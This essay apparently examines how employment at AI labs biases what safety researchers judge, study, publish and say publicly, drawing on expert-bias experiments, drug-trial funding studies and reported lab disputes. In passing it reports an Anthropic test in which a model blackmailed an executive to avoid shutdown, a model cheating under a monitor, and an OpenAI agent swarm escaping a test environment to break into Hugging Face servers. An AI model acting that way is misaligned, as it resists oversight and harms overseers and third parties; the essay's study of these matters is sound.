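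Suppose a researcher at an AI lab reads 100 transcripts in which a model told its user something false, and has to judge whether the model was deceptive or just confused in each. Ten are clearly deception, 70 are clearly confusion, and 20 could be either. If she splits the unclear ones evenly, she reports 20 cases of deception. If she is hoping for good news and counts only four of the unclear ones as deception, she reports 14.

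Now suppose that 60 of the transcripts are unclear and only 30 are clearly confusion. Splitting the unclear ones evenly gives 40 cases of deception, and the hopeful reading gives 22. She is as hopeful as before, but her report now leaves out 18 cases instead of six. A colleague who checked any one of her decisions would probably find it reasonable.

### Whether pay matters more than having a side

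Moore and colleagues also gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical problems that the accounting rules didn't settle. Half read that the company whose accounts they were checking had hired them, and half read that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second group 21%.

The company was fictional, and nobody would reward the auditors for approving anything. They also had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned bias, and they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The difference was modest, and the auditors' own valuations didn't differ significantly between the groups. The experiment is decent evidence that merely imagining a client can affect a professional's judgement, but it needs support from the other experiments.

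In the experiment with advisers, Moore and colleagues varied the form of pay. Some advisers got a fixed fee, some got more if their client made a better deal, and some could get a bonus chosen by their client afterwards. The form of pay made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates. Even the estimates of those on a fixed fee favoured their clients, although these advisers gained nothing by it and could lose the bonus for accuracy.

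This fits Drake Thomas's view that equity is a smaller source of bias at Anthropic than other things. But the experiment can't show what millions of dollars in shares would do, because the advisers had only a few dollars at stake. It also had only about nine advisers for each combination of client and pay, so it would probably have detected only a very large effect. It does show that a fixed salary doesn't guarantee neutrality.

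Personal contact with clients didn't make a clear difference either. In another version, some advisers never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes chatting with them about their home towns and hobbies. Advisers who had met or sat beside their clients leaned toward them more on average, but the difference could have been due to chance. This version also tested only brief small talk, which is a poor substitute for years of working with someone.

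### Drug trials

Medicine has much more evidence about money, from research that people use to make real decisions. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by a drug or device's manufacturer with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reported more favourable results and conclusions.

Sponsored studies favour a product about 30% more often than independent ones, Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, said in the Sydney Morning Herald's *Big pharma funding biases drug trials in favour of a sponsor's product* (2017). If 50 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 65 of 100 sponsored ones would. The 30% describes how often studies favour a product, not how much they exaggerate its benefits. Nineteen of the papers compared the size of the benefits, but the reviewers couldn't combine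 their results, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

Some of the difference may be innocent, because a company that has spent years developing a drug may pay for a large trial only if it already has good reason to think the drug works. Lundh and colleagues found that the usual checks for flaws in a study's methods didn't explain the difference, but a study could pass those checks even if its question was chosen to suit the sponsor.

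A smaller comparison in the same review, based on six papers, is more relevant to honest judgement because it looked at whether studies' written conclusions agreed with their own results. Agreement was about 17% less common in the sponsored studies, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. A sponsor that funds only promising drugs should get better results, but there is no innocent reason for its studies' conclusions not to match those results. We can't tell how many of the mismatched conclusions came from scientists who believed them and how many came from the company's marketing department, though the difference doesn't matter to a doctor deciding what to prescribe.

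### When someone else chooses the auditor

If good intentions and warnings do so little, changing whom the expert works for may help more. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution, but each plant chose and paid its own. The auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher.

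In a two-year experiment, Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some of the plants at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed when they should have failed. The plants also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a false report.

Unlike Murrie's experts, many of the Gujarat auditors probably knew their reports were false, because honest mistakes don't usually cluster just below a legal limit. The threat of a recheck can stop someone from lying, but it may have little effect on someone who sincerely believes a hopeful reading of unclear evidence. In that case, a recheck would be useful mainly because it gives everyone else a second opinion.

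Assigning auditors at random could also help with sincere bias. Moore's advisers had a client however they were paid. In Gujarat, a plant could no longer reward a friendly auditor by rehiring him, so he had less reason to think of the plant as his client. Duflo and colleagues got much better reports without finding more honest auditors, but they changed the choice of auditor, the source of pay and the checking together, so we can't say how much each contributed.

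### How far a lab resembles these professions

Many safety researchers joined a lab because they think AI could kill everyone, themselves included. They therefore have a reason to judge risk accurately that none of these experts had, since they could die if they underestimate how dangerous a model is. A forensic psychologist, for example, will probably never meet the offender she assesses as too low a risk.

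This should make her try hard to be right, but trying hard may not be enough. Moore's advisers stood to gain a few dollars from an accurate estimate and were still biased. Stark and Milyavsky describe another experiment in which students playing prosecutors and defence lawyers could win 100 euros for predicting a court's ruling, and the money didn't reduce their bias. Survival matters far more than 100 euros, but a reward for accuracy helps only people who suspect they are inaccurate.

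Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 civil trials in California, in which 61% of plaintiffs and 24% of defendants had rejected a settlement offer that was better than the trial result. Lawyers with more years of experience did no better. These figures overstate how often people misjudge their cases, because those who judged well were more likely to settle before trial. Still, the lawyers and their clients had strong reasons to judge well, and the defendants who misjudged lost over a million dollars on average.

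Fear of dying can also distort a researcher's judgement. Someone who believes her company will build a very powerful model whatever she says may badly want to believe it is safe. Other people respond to fear by checking everything twice. I don't know of any evidence on which reaction is more common among lab staff.

A better reason for optimism is that a safety researcher's job is sometimes to find fault. Murrie's experts leaned toward the risk scores their supposed employer wanted, including when it wanted high ones. If a lab asks a researcher to break its model's safeguards and praises her when she succeeds, loyalty to that role may lead her to overstate the danger. But when 16 Anthropic employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace junior researchers, the company's safety argument depended on their saying no. We should therefore expect more bias towards release from people who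 help to justify it than from people whose task is to find reasons against it, even if they have the same employer and the same number of shares.

Labs look worse in other respects. The tests that Murrie's experts used had years of research behind them, and courts eventually learn whether an offender commits another crime. There is no agreed test for whether a model would deceive its supervisors once it had a real chance to gain by doing so. Some questions at labs are much clearer, such as whether a model broke into a practice network, and I expect little bias in the answers. But a decision to release a model usually depends on an overall judgement that combines clear and unclear results.

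A court also hears experts from both sides, so if they lean in opposite directions, the judge can at least see that they disagree. Before a lab releases a model, most of the people who know it well work for the lab. An outside tester may get a few weeks with it, but no opposing team has both the same access and a mandate to argue that the lab should wait.

Financial and personal ties at a lab are also stronger and last longer. Murrie's experts reviewed a few files for a fee, and Moore's auditors only had to imagine a client. Lab researchers spend years among colleagues they like and may hold shares worth millions. Moore's work gives no sign that bias grows in proportion to pay, so we can't simply scale up the experimental results to match the years or dollars involved. But if such slight ties can bias experienced professionals, it would be surprising if much stronger ones had no effect on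 people whose work is less clearly defined.

The comparison undermines the most natural defence of a safety researcher, that she is honest, knows about the problem and cares about the outcome, because most of the experts in these studies could probably have said the same about themselves. It doesn't establish how biased any particular researcher is.

### Trying the experiment at a lab

A lab could run a version of Murrie's experiment on its own staff. It would collect a few hundred ambiguous transcripts from several companies' models and remove anything that identified the models. It would then tell half of its safety researchers that a given set came from its own model, and the other half that it came from a competitor's. Everyone would rate how worrying each transcript was.

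If the researchers called 20% of the transcripts deceptive when they thought a competitor had made the model, and 14% when they thought their employer had, the label alone would account for the difference. Knowing their own model better couldn't explain it, because both groups would be reading the same text. The lab would need to tell participants afterwards that it had misled them, and some staff might recognise a model by its style. To separate the job's effect from differences in who takes the job, the lab would also have to test people on their first day and again later. But each test would probably take a participant less than a day.

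Even before the result is in, labs could have people rate unclear transcripts without knowing whose model produced them. That won't work for the final decision about a release, because everyone will know which model they are discussing. The Gujarat experiment is a better guide for that decision. Anthropic's plan to bring in independent evaluators would give it outside opinions, but the plants in Gujarat had outside auditors too, and the problem was that the plants chose and paid them. An evaluator would have less reason to please a lab if a regulator or a group of labs assigned her to it and paid her from a shared fund. Someone else could repeat a random sample of her tests, provided that the lab let them use the model too.

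## How a lab shapes what its safety researchers study and publish

A safety researcher with sound judgement can still add to a misleading picture of AI's dangers, even if no one asks her to write anything false, because other people at her lab help decide which studies she runs and which ones are published. Her manager approves the topic, executives allocate chips and staff, and lawyers and press officers review the draft.

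### Choosing a topic

A lab researcher usually agrees on her topic with her manager, and both tend to do better if the work improves a product. An OpenAI employee who studies extreme risks wrote in an online discussion that the company openly encourages safety work that also makes its models more capable, and that colleagues are generally confused when he says he would rather his work didn't. He said OpenAI also rewards people more for changing a product than for writing a paper. He had never met resistance when publishing research that drew attention to extreme risks, but he thought few people there had much reason to start such research.

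He admitted that he is unusually willing to ignore incentives, and he expects fewer promotions and less respect as a result. Someone else replied that they had met resistance at OpenAI on a few projects, and he accepted that the company had probably blocked other people's papers too. His easy experience is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI treats a typical author, but his account of the rewards is better evidence because he has no obvious motive to make his employer look worse.

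Researchers also avoid topics they expect reviewers to block. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that this affected which projects people were willing to take on, since nobody wants to spend a lot of time on a paper the company may never clear. Outsiders can't count these decisions, because a study that nobody started leaves no draft or rejection.

Researchers' freedom probably varies by lab and team. When a critic wrote that most labs' safety teams exist mainly to avoid scaring the public, another participant called this very false of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and fairly false of OpenAI. He thought a lot depended on whether a team looked for useful work that its company wouldn't resist or just did what earned rewards. But even a team that looks for useful work is limited to what its company will tolerate.

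A lab's preferences can spread beyond its own staff. Many newcomers to the field want to work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told people this surge of interest was misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right about the cause, comparing a lab's topics with those of outside researchers will understate the lab's influence, because the lab has partly shaped what the outsiders study.

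### What companies and universities publish

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared safety and reliability research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from these institutions, dated January 2020 to March 2025, and used a keyword search followed by an AI model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. An AI model then sorted each of these into one of eight categories, using its title and abstract. If half of a paper's authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper.

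The companies' safety papers increasingly dealt with alignment, meaning getting models to behave as people intend, and with testing, most of which happens before release. The companies published little about how models affect the people who use them, and by the end of the period they had left research on bias almost entirely to universities.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the shift toward alignment research to commercial incentives, but also to the influence of people who worry about human extinction and see the model itself as the source of danger. Many safety researchers would have chosen to study alignment at a university too. Because alignment also improves products, the company's interests and the researchers' own convictions could each explain the shift, and counting papers can't show which did.

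Strauss and colleagues also searched for keywords about high-risk uses, such as medicine and finance, and problems such as misinformation, persuasion and made-up answers. These topics appeared in 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. The whole gap comes from medicine and misinformation, which together make up about 3% of the universities' papers and 1% of the companies'. Several of these universities run hospitals, which could explain much of the difference in medicine. On the remaining subjects, the companies' share was at least as large as the universities', and it was about twice as large on factual and coding errors, which customers notice.

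About 0.4% of papers in each group dealt with persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour. Neither group had published on addiction to chatbots or on people forming relationships with them. This looks more like a gap across the whole field than a distortion specific to companies. The companies also devoted about 16% of their papers to safety in general, compared with 12% in the other group.

Strauss and colleagues' method has weaknesses. They gave each paper only one category, so several papers on flattery ended up under alignment and had to be counted separately. They didn't search Meta's website, and 92 papers had no abstract. They also left out system cards, the reports that companies publish alongside new models, which describe much of the companies' testing.

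A bigger problem is that a count of published papers doesn't show whether a missing study was never run or just never released. A former OpenAI employee wrote that most of the company's safety work goes unpublished, and that he had seen more work there on practical risks, such as abuse and self-harm, than on theoretical ones, such as AI systems seeking power. The employee who studies extreme risks agreed that the unpublished work is mostly practical. If they are right, OpenAI may have studied the everyday harms of its products but published little about them. Different rewards would fix neglect of a topic, but if the research has been done and not published, the lab would need to release it.

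### Chips and staff

Executives decide how much computing power safety research gets, and a chip used for that research can't train or run a product at the same time. In July 2023 OpenAI committed to safety work at least 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. A company that made such a promise when it had 10,000 chips would have to give its safety researchers 2,000, which would be only 2% of its chips if it later had 100,000. OpenAI and its critics have also disagreed about who was supposed to get the 20%. One critic read a later letter from the company as denying that it had ever promised computing power to Superalignment, its team for controlling AI much smarter than people.

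Executives also decide who works on what. Fortune (2024) reported in August that about 16 of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) were left. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also quit, described the departures as people "individually giving up", not as a coordinated protest. Two months later OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving, and its economic researchers moved to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024).

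By July 2026, Google had within a year reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the papers on AlphaFold, its Nobel-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins, according to a Financial Times report described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Their success didn't protect them from reassignment, so safety researchers probably can't count on staying on their projects either.

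A team's department also matters because it determines whose approval the team needs. Google's *Building for our AI future* said in 2024 that the company was moving some of its responsible-AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In August 2026, Google announced that it would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

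Google moved DeepMind's AI responsibility team into global affairs, which runs the company's lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building.

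Leaving DeepMind could in principle have helped the team, since its managers would no longer be the people who want to ship the model. An internal audit department would have suited it well. But lobbyists also have a stake in what regulators hear about a model, and Google's reasoning in 2024 implies that the team lost something by moving away from the people who build the model. The move was due in early September, so it is too soon to see an effect on what the team publishes.

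### How authors present a result

Authors choose which part of a result to emphasise, usually with advice from managers and press officers. Suppose a monitor catches 90 of a model's 100 attempts to cheat. An author could accurately report either that the monitor catches nine in ten attempts or that the model cheats undetected in one in ten. The first version would help the company sell the model to a cautious bank, and its author can expect fewer questions from colleagues.

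A former OpenAI researcher told the magazine Transformer that there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds a lot of safety research outside the labs. The magazine discloses this, and the article is at least as critical of the outside groups as of the labs.

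Some researchers face pressure in the other direction, toward results that alarm people. In a well-known Anthropic experiment, a model working at a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It often threatened to expose the affair. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people".

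A vivid experiment can be honest, and this one usefully showed that a model would resort to blackmail under conditions that researchers had built. But someone who wants politicians to remember a result will choose the most striking of several scenarios, and its fame is not evidence of how often models behave this way in ordinary use. Transformer quotes critics of research on scheming AI who share this concern. They argue that the researchers mostly belong to a tight-knit group that already expects very powerful AI soon, and may over-interpret what they see as signs of "rogue" behaviour.

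It is also unclear whether a result like the blackmail one goes against Anthropic's interests. It makes the company's product look bad, but it also supports the view that AI is dangerous and that careful companies should be the ones building it, so an alarming paper from a lab doesn't prove that its researchers were resisting their employer.

### Internal review

Once a paper is written, people who had no part in the research can delay or stop its publication. The former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Their comments were mostly about how things would look and rarely about whether the research was right.

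Even when these reviewers are conscientious, their incentives favor holding papers back. People will ask who approved a paper that leads to a bad headline or a lawsuit, but hardly anyone will ever know about a withheld paper that would have warned the public about something.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish, citing seven current and former staff (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to passages quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), the company had begun to hold "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and authors often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved to come out. One researcher couldn't imagine the company now releasing its transformer papers, which introduced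 the design that most language models use.

Some DeepMind papers were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the company held back work in which Google's own models performed worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. These outlets relied on the same newspaper report, so they count as one piece of evidence. Strauss and colleagues independently found that DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, but several of the universities they studied also published less that year.

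Google's reason for protecting OpenAI may have been to avoid provoking a rival that could publish faults in Google's own models. Whatever the reason, readers can't rely on competition between labs to expose such faults. If every lab withholds the faults it finds in its own models and in other labs' models, only outsiders are left to report them, and they have less access.

A lab can also have good reasons not to publish. A method that stops models from cheating on programming tests would help a competitor sell a better model. A list of the dangerous requests that a model still answers would help people who want to misuse it. Details of how researchers catch a deceptive model could end up in the training data of the next one, which might learn to hide its deception better. And writing a publishable paper takes time that some researchers would rather spend on the next experiment. But a lab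 with an embarrassing result could give any of these reasons, and an outsider would have no way to check whether it was the real one.

Disputes about this are older than the current boom. Timnit Gebru lost her job on Google's AI ethics team in 2020 after a disagreement over a paper on the risks of large language models. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* calls this a firing, while Google maintained that she had resigned. (DeepMind staff now also object to contracts that limit what they can say about the company, as Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, reports, though Google has changed the terms for new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026).)

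### OpenAI's economists

In 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research, such as how many jobs AI might replace. At least two employees reportedly quit over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One was Tom Cunningham, now at METR. Around the time he left, he wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was more or less working as the company's advocacy arm.

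Chatterji, who had taken over the team, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. OpenAI had put its economists in the same kind of department that Google later moved its responsibility team into. Chatterji's team had recently announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That may well be true, but readers who see the time saved but not the research on lost jobs will get the wrong idea.

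Brundage had made a similar complaint when he left in 2024. He wrote that OpenAI's output was reviewed from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. Fortune, reporting on his departure, recalled that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had berated Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company.

OpenAI (2026) has since invited outside economists to do research through an Economic Research Exchange, which it announced in June. By August it had listed the first group of researchers. In its call for proposals, OpenAI (2026) offers each project $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and privacy-protected data on how people use its products. Some of the suggested questions are awkward for the company, such as which occupations are losing work and who isn't benefiting from AI.

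The researchers design and analyse their studies independently, but they must share interim findings with OpenAI and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The company's stated reasons are accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Reviewers can check accuracy and privacy against a standard, but "appropriate context" could mean almost anything, including a request to make findings about job losses less prominent. The programme therefore gives outside researchers more control over their analysis than over whether and how it is published.

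### Release or silence

Senior managers also decide when to publish the results of a new model's safety tests. At an international summit in 2024, Google and other companies promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that explains how a company built and tested a model. It published a simplified six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune (2025). This does not suggest that Google was hiding a bad result, but Google benefited from launching the model before people could read even a short account of its tests.

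Selective release can mislead people even if every author is honest. Suppose a lab's researchers finish 20 equally careful studies, ten with reassuring results and ten with alarming ones. The lab releases nine of the reassuring papers and five of the alarming ones, and it has a respectable reason for withholding each of the other six. Nine of the 14 published papers, or 64%, are then reassuring, compared with half of all the studies.

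Now suppose the researchers had considered 30 studies and dropped ten because they didn't expect the lab to clear them. Two of the ten would have had reassuring results and eight alarming ones. If all 30 studies had been run, only 12, or 40%, would have had reassuring results. Someone who read all of the lab's unpublished papers could correct the public's 64% to 50%, but couldn't get to 40%, because the dropped studies never produced papers.

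A lab's published papers can make AI look more dangerous than its full set of studies would, so readers can't correct for selective publication by assuming the record is too rosy. A company that wants to look responsible, or whose researchers want to alert politicians, might release nine alarming papers and five reassuring ones from the same 20 studies. If readers knew how often a lab released each kind of result, they could work out the original mix, but no lab appears to publish those rates.

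### Making the record representative

One remedy is to register studies in advance, as medical journals require for drug trials. Before starting a safety study, a researcher would tell an outside body her question, her method and what she planned to measure. The body could keep the entry sealed for a year to protect trade secrets, then publish it so anyone could see which studies had never reported a result.

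Labs run too many small experiments to register them all, and a researcher could run an experiment privately and register it only if the results looked promising. Registration would work best for the tests that a lab uses to justify releasing a model, since there are fewer of these and the lab knows about them in advance. OpenAI could start with its economists. Its call for proposals lists a "design lock" as a suggested milestone, so the company should soon have a list of what each study was meant to measure. If it published that list, anyone could see which results were missing.

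Another remedy is to let an outsider read the unpublished results under a confidentiality agreement and report only the totals. In the example, she would report that the lab had finished 20 studies and published 14, and that five of the six it withheld were alarming. Readers could then correct their impression without learning anything that would help a competitor.

Neither remedy would recover the ten studies that nobody started, so outsiders would have to do that research themselves. Strauss and colleagues want companies to open their records of how people use their models. Vetted academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would get more, and both the researchers and the participating companies would have legal protection. Regulators could demand the remaining records. These records would help outsiders study harms that are already happening to users, but studying the dangers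 of an unreleased model would require access to the model itself. The outsiders would also need a guaranteed right to publish. Strauss and colleagues note that companies' partnerships with academics typically require corporate approval before publication, so the missing studies would face the same review that discouraged people from starting them.

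## What insiders say to colleagues and what they say to outsiders

An outsider who can't rely on a lab's published papers could ask its researchers directly, but a researcher may tell a journalist or regulator much less than she tells her colleagues. She has promised to keep the company's secrets, needs permission for many public appearances, and may fear for her job. She may also keep quiet out of kindness, for example to avoid embarrassing a friend whose team made a mistake.

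Suppose a researcher thinks her lab released a model two months too early. Over lunch she tells her colleagues so and names the test the team skipped. At a conference the next week she can't mention the test, because it is confidential, and without it her complaint would sound like a grudge. So she says every lab could do more testing. This is true and nobody ordered her to say it, but her audience learns almost nothing about the model.

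The journalist Jasmine Sun told the podcast host Qureshi in June 2026 that she had asked researchers at frontier labs, off the record, what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all of them had no idea, and most said it was a scary time and that few jobs would be left. Sun didn't compare these answers with what the same people say in public, so they don't show whether the two differ. She also thinks the companies' leaders are already very open about the risks.

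Insiders sometimes hide their worries from each other too. Sun describes "doomer" as a low-status label in Silicon Valley, which could make a worried engineer more candid with an outside friend than with her own team. She thinks technical safety work is better protected from the stigma, partly because famous AI pioneers share the concern.

### Permission to speak

In an online discussion, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind described how he thinks large companies handle interviews. Companies let employees talk to journalists if they trust them not to say anything that would make a damaging headline. Press officers often require the right to edit a podcast, and the hosts have a reason to agree because they want to interview other people from the lab. Employees can still discuss danger, but using jargon is safer for them because the term "self-exfiltration" attracts less attention than talk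 of a model escaping from its data centre.

He says only true things in interviews and avoids topics where he can't say anything worthwhile. He thinks listeners should assume that anyone representing a large company isn't fully speaking their mind, and he was a little sad that some people might draw the wrong conclusions from a podcast he had recently recorded. But interviews are a small part of his work, and he thinks he does more good through his research and his influence on the company.

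One critic thought this drawback was much greater, because people who hear safety researchers cheerfully explain their plans conclude that the scientists have things under control. He wanted researchers who would prefer a worldwide halt to say so in passing whenever they discuss their work. If a lab stopped a researcher from giving interviews because she said this, he thought she should probably leave and say why.

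The DeepMind researcher replied that press officers are just trying to avoid bad publicity, so their decisions are weak evidence of how senior managers would respond to a real danger. He worried more that executives would start to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He preferred to make the case in internal channels, where colleagues would see it and there was less risk.

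Saving her frankest remarks for executives may be the best way for a researcher to influence a company, but outsiders can't see it happening. They also can't tell whether her mild public comments reflect mild views or tact. Calm interviews are therefore weak evidence that lab staff aren't worried.

Explicit rules are only part of the problem. A former employee of both OpenAI and DeepMind said he felt vaguely afraid to talk publicly while at OpenAI, even when he hardly cared whether he stayed. In hindsight, he often had nothing specific to fear. He suggested starting with statements that a company could not fire someone for without obviously acting unjustly.

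The same fact about a speaker can help with one audience and hurt with the other. A commenter under Carlsmith's statement pointed out that someone without shares in the company is more credible to the public, but someone with shares may be more persuasive to colleagues. A shareholder can tell them that a delay will cost her money too.

### What Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic

Before he started at Anthropic, Carlsmith settled what he could say in public. He needs the company's approval to publish anything specifically about his work there, such as Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself and that Anthropic's communications staff haven't approved the piece. He also keeps those staff informally updated on what he plans to write about AI.

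Under these terms, Carlsmith could publish an essay calling for a treaty to halt AI development without approval, but he would need approval to publish a finding that Claude ignored part of its constitution under pressure. Anthropic has good reasons to protect confidential work, but the approval requirement lets it block him from publishing on the subject he knows best, which is also the one outsiders know least about.

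Telling the communications staff about his plans gives them a chance to raise concerns before he publishes, though it doesn't give them a veto over his other writing. He might find a polite request from a colleague harder to ignore than a formal objection.

Carlsmith thought social pressure could still restrict what he says, even where the rules don't. He also thought people would scrutinise his opinions differently once he worked for an AI company, which might put him off speaking at all, and he expected to have less time to write. He did not expect confidential information to affect his writing on broader questions much.

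He wrote that he wouldn't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak out every time he disagreed with it. This is a reasonable way to treat an employer, but it means readers can't take his silence about a decision as approval.

### How secrets affect listening

Secrecy also changes how insiders listen to outsiders. Ellsberg warned Kissinger that people with secret information quickly get used to having it, forget what it was like not to know, and start to think that everyone else is a fool. As a result, he said, they stop learning from people without it.

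Ellsberg thought that this also changes how they speak. An official who has to hide what he knows starts to think mainly about what he wants the other person to believe, so he can't argue with her honestly. In a later conversation, Ellsberg urged Kissinger to read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of US decisions about Vietnam. Kissinger doubted that he had anything to learn from them, and by Ellsberg's account he dismissed some people's views because "they didn't have clearances".

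Someone posted Ellsberg's warning under the lab insider's list of six distortions, and someone replied that it matched their own experience exactly. That is one person's testimony, and insiders' judgements should be easier to check at a lab than at an intelligence agency, because governments can keep a report secret for decades, while a lab usually releases a model, or a better one, within months. A researcher who dismissed an academic's objection in March because the academic hadn't seen the new model could check in September whether the objection was right, if she had written it down and still cared.

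Employees also hear explanations from their leaders that outsiders don't. One commenter on a post criticizing Anthropic argued that these explanations would reassure staff whether or not they were true. To outsiders, several of the company's decisions, such as accepting investment from Gulf states, seemed to conflict with its mission. Employees had presumably heard good reasons for each one. But leaders who had drifted from the mission could also give persuasive reasons, and they would know things that their staff couldn't check.

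Suppose an employee is 80% confident that her company's leaders are still putting safety first. If they are, there is a 95% chance that their explanation for a worrying decision will satisfy her. If they aren't, the chance is 90%, because they are clever and she likes them. If the explanation satisfies her, her confidence should rise only to about 81%. In practice she will probably feel much more reassured than that.

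Thomas, the Anthropic employee who thinks equity has little effect on his decisions, found a coordinated deception extremely implausible, partly because so many of his colleagues had already quit OpenAI in protest. He thought it much more likely that well-meaning leaders would be biased, or would report events selectively without feeling they were deceiving anyone. This worry is more realistic, but it makes the employee's position harder, because a leader who believes his own explanation will probably be more convincing than one who is lying.

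She could ask for evidence that would show whether the explanation is wrong. If her managers say they skipped a test only because the equipment wasn't ready, she can ask when they will run it and whether she may see the result. The commenter also advised employees to decide in advance what they would do if they concluded their leaders had abandoned the mission.

### Agreements that ban criticism

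Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't know why former staff didn't criticise the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

After the terms became public, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about them. He also said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the terms and released most former staff from their promises. But the threat could have kept people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out.

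In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter. They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns about the risks their companies were creating. Platformer noted that they accused OpenAI of recklessness without offering many details. The letter alone doesn't show whether the agreements kept the signatories from giving details or they had no specific scandal to report.

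That summer, Kokotajlo told Fortune there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He said his own concerns about the culture began before November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon brought him back.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI. When he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He said his warning was not a marketing stunt.

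Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon's remarks to Axios were milder than his posts. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His remarks and posts are compatible, because a company could follow all its safety rules and still be building something too dangerous, too fast. But someone who read only the posts would probably expect him to have witnessed specific misconduct.

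Fortune describes Coxon as a researcher but doesn't say that he worked on safety, so his case is better evidence about lab staff in general than about safety researchers. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their replies are in one respect better evidence of independence than his resignation, because the two employees criticised Anthropic while they still depended on it. But they spoke at an unusually good time, since punishing them while millions of people were reading the posts would have looked terrible.

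### The OpenAI dismissals

A few weeks later OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company had revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. METR later published an outside review of how OpenAI monitors its agents.

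OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini writes that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the specific reasons (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

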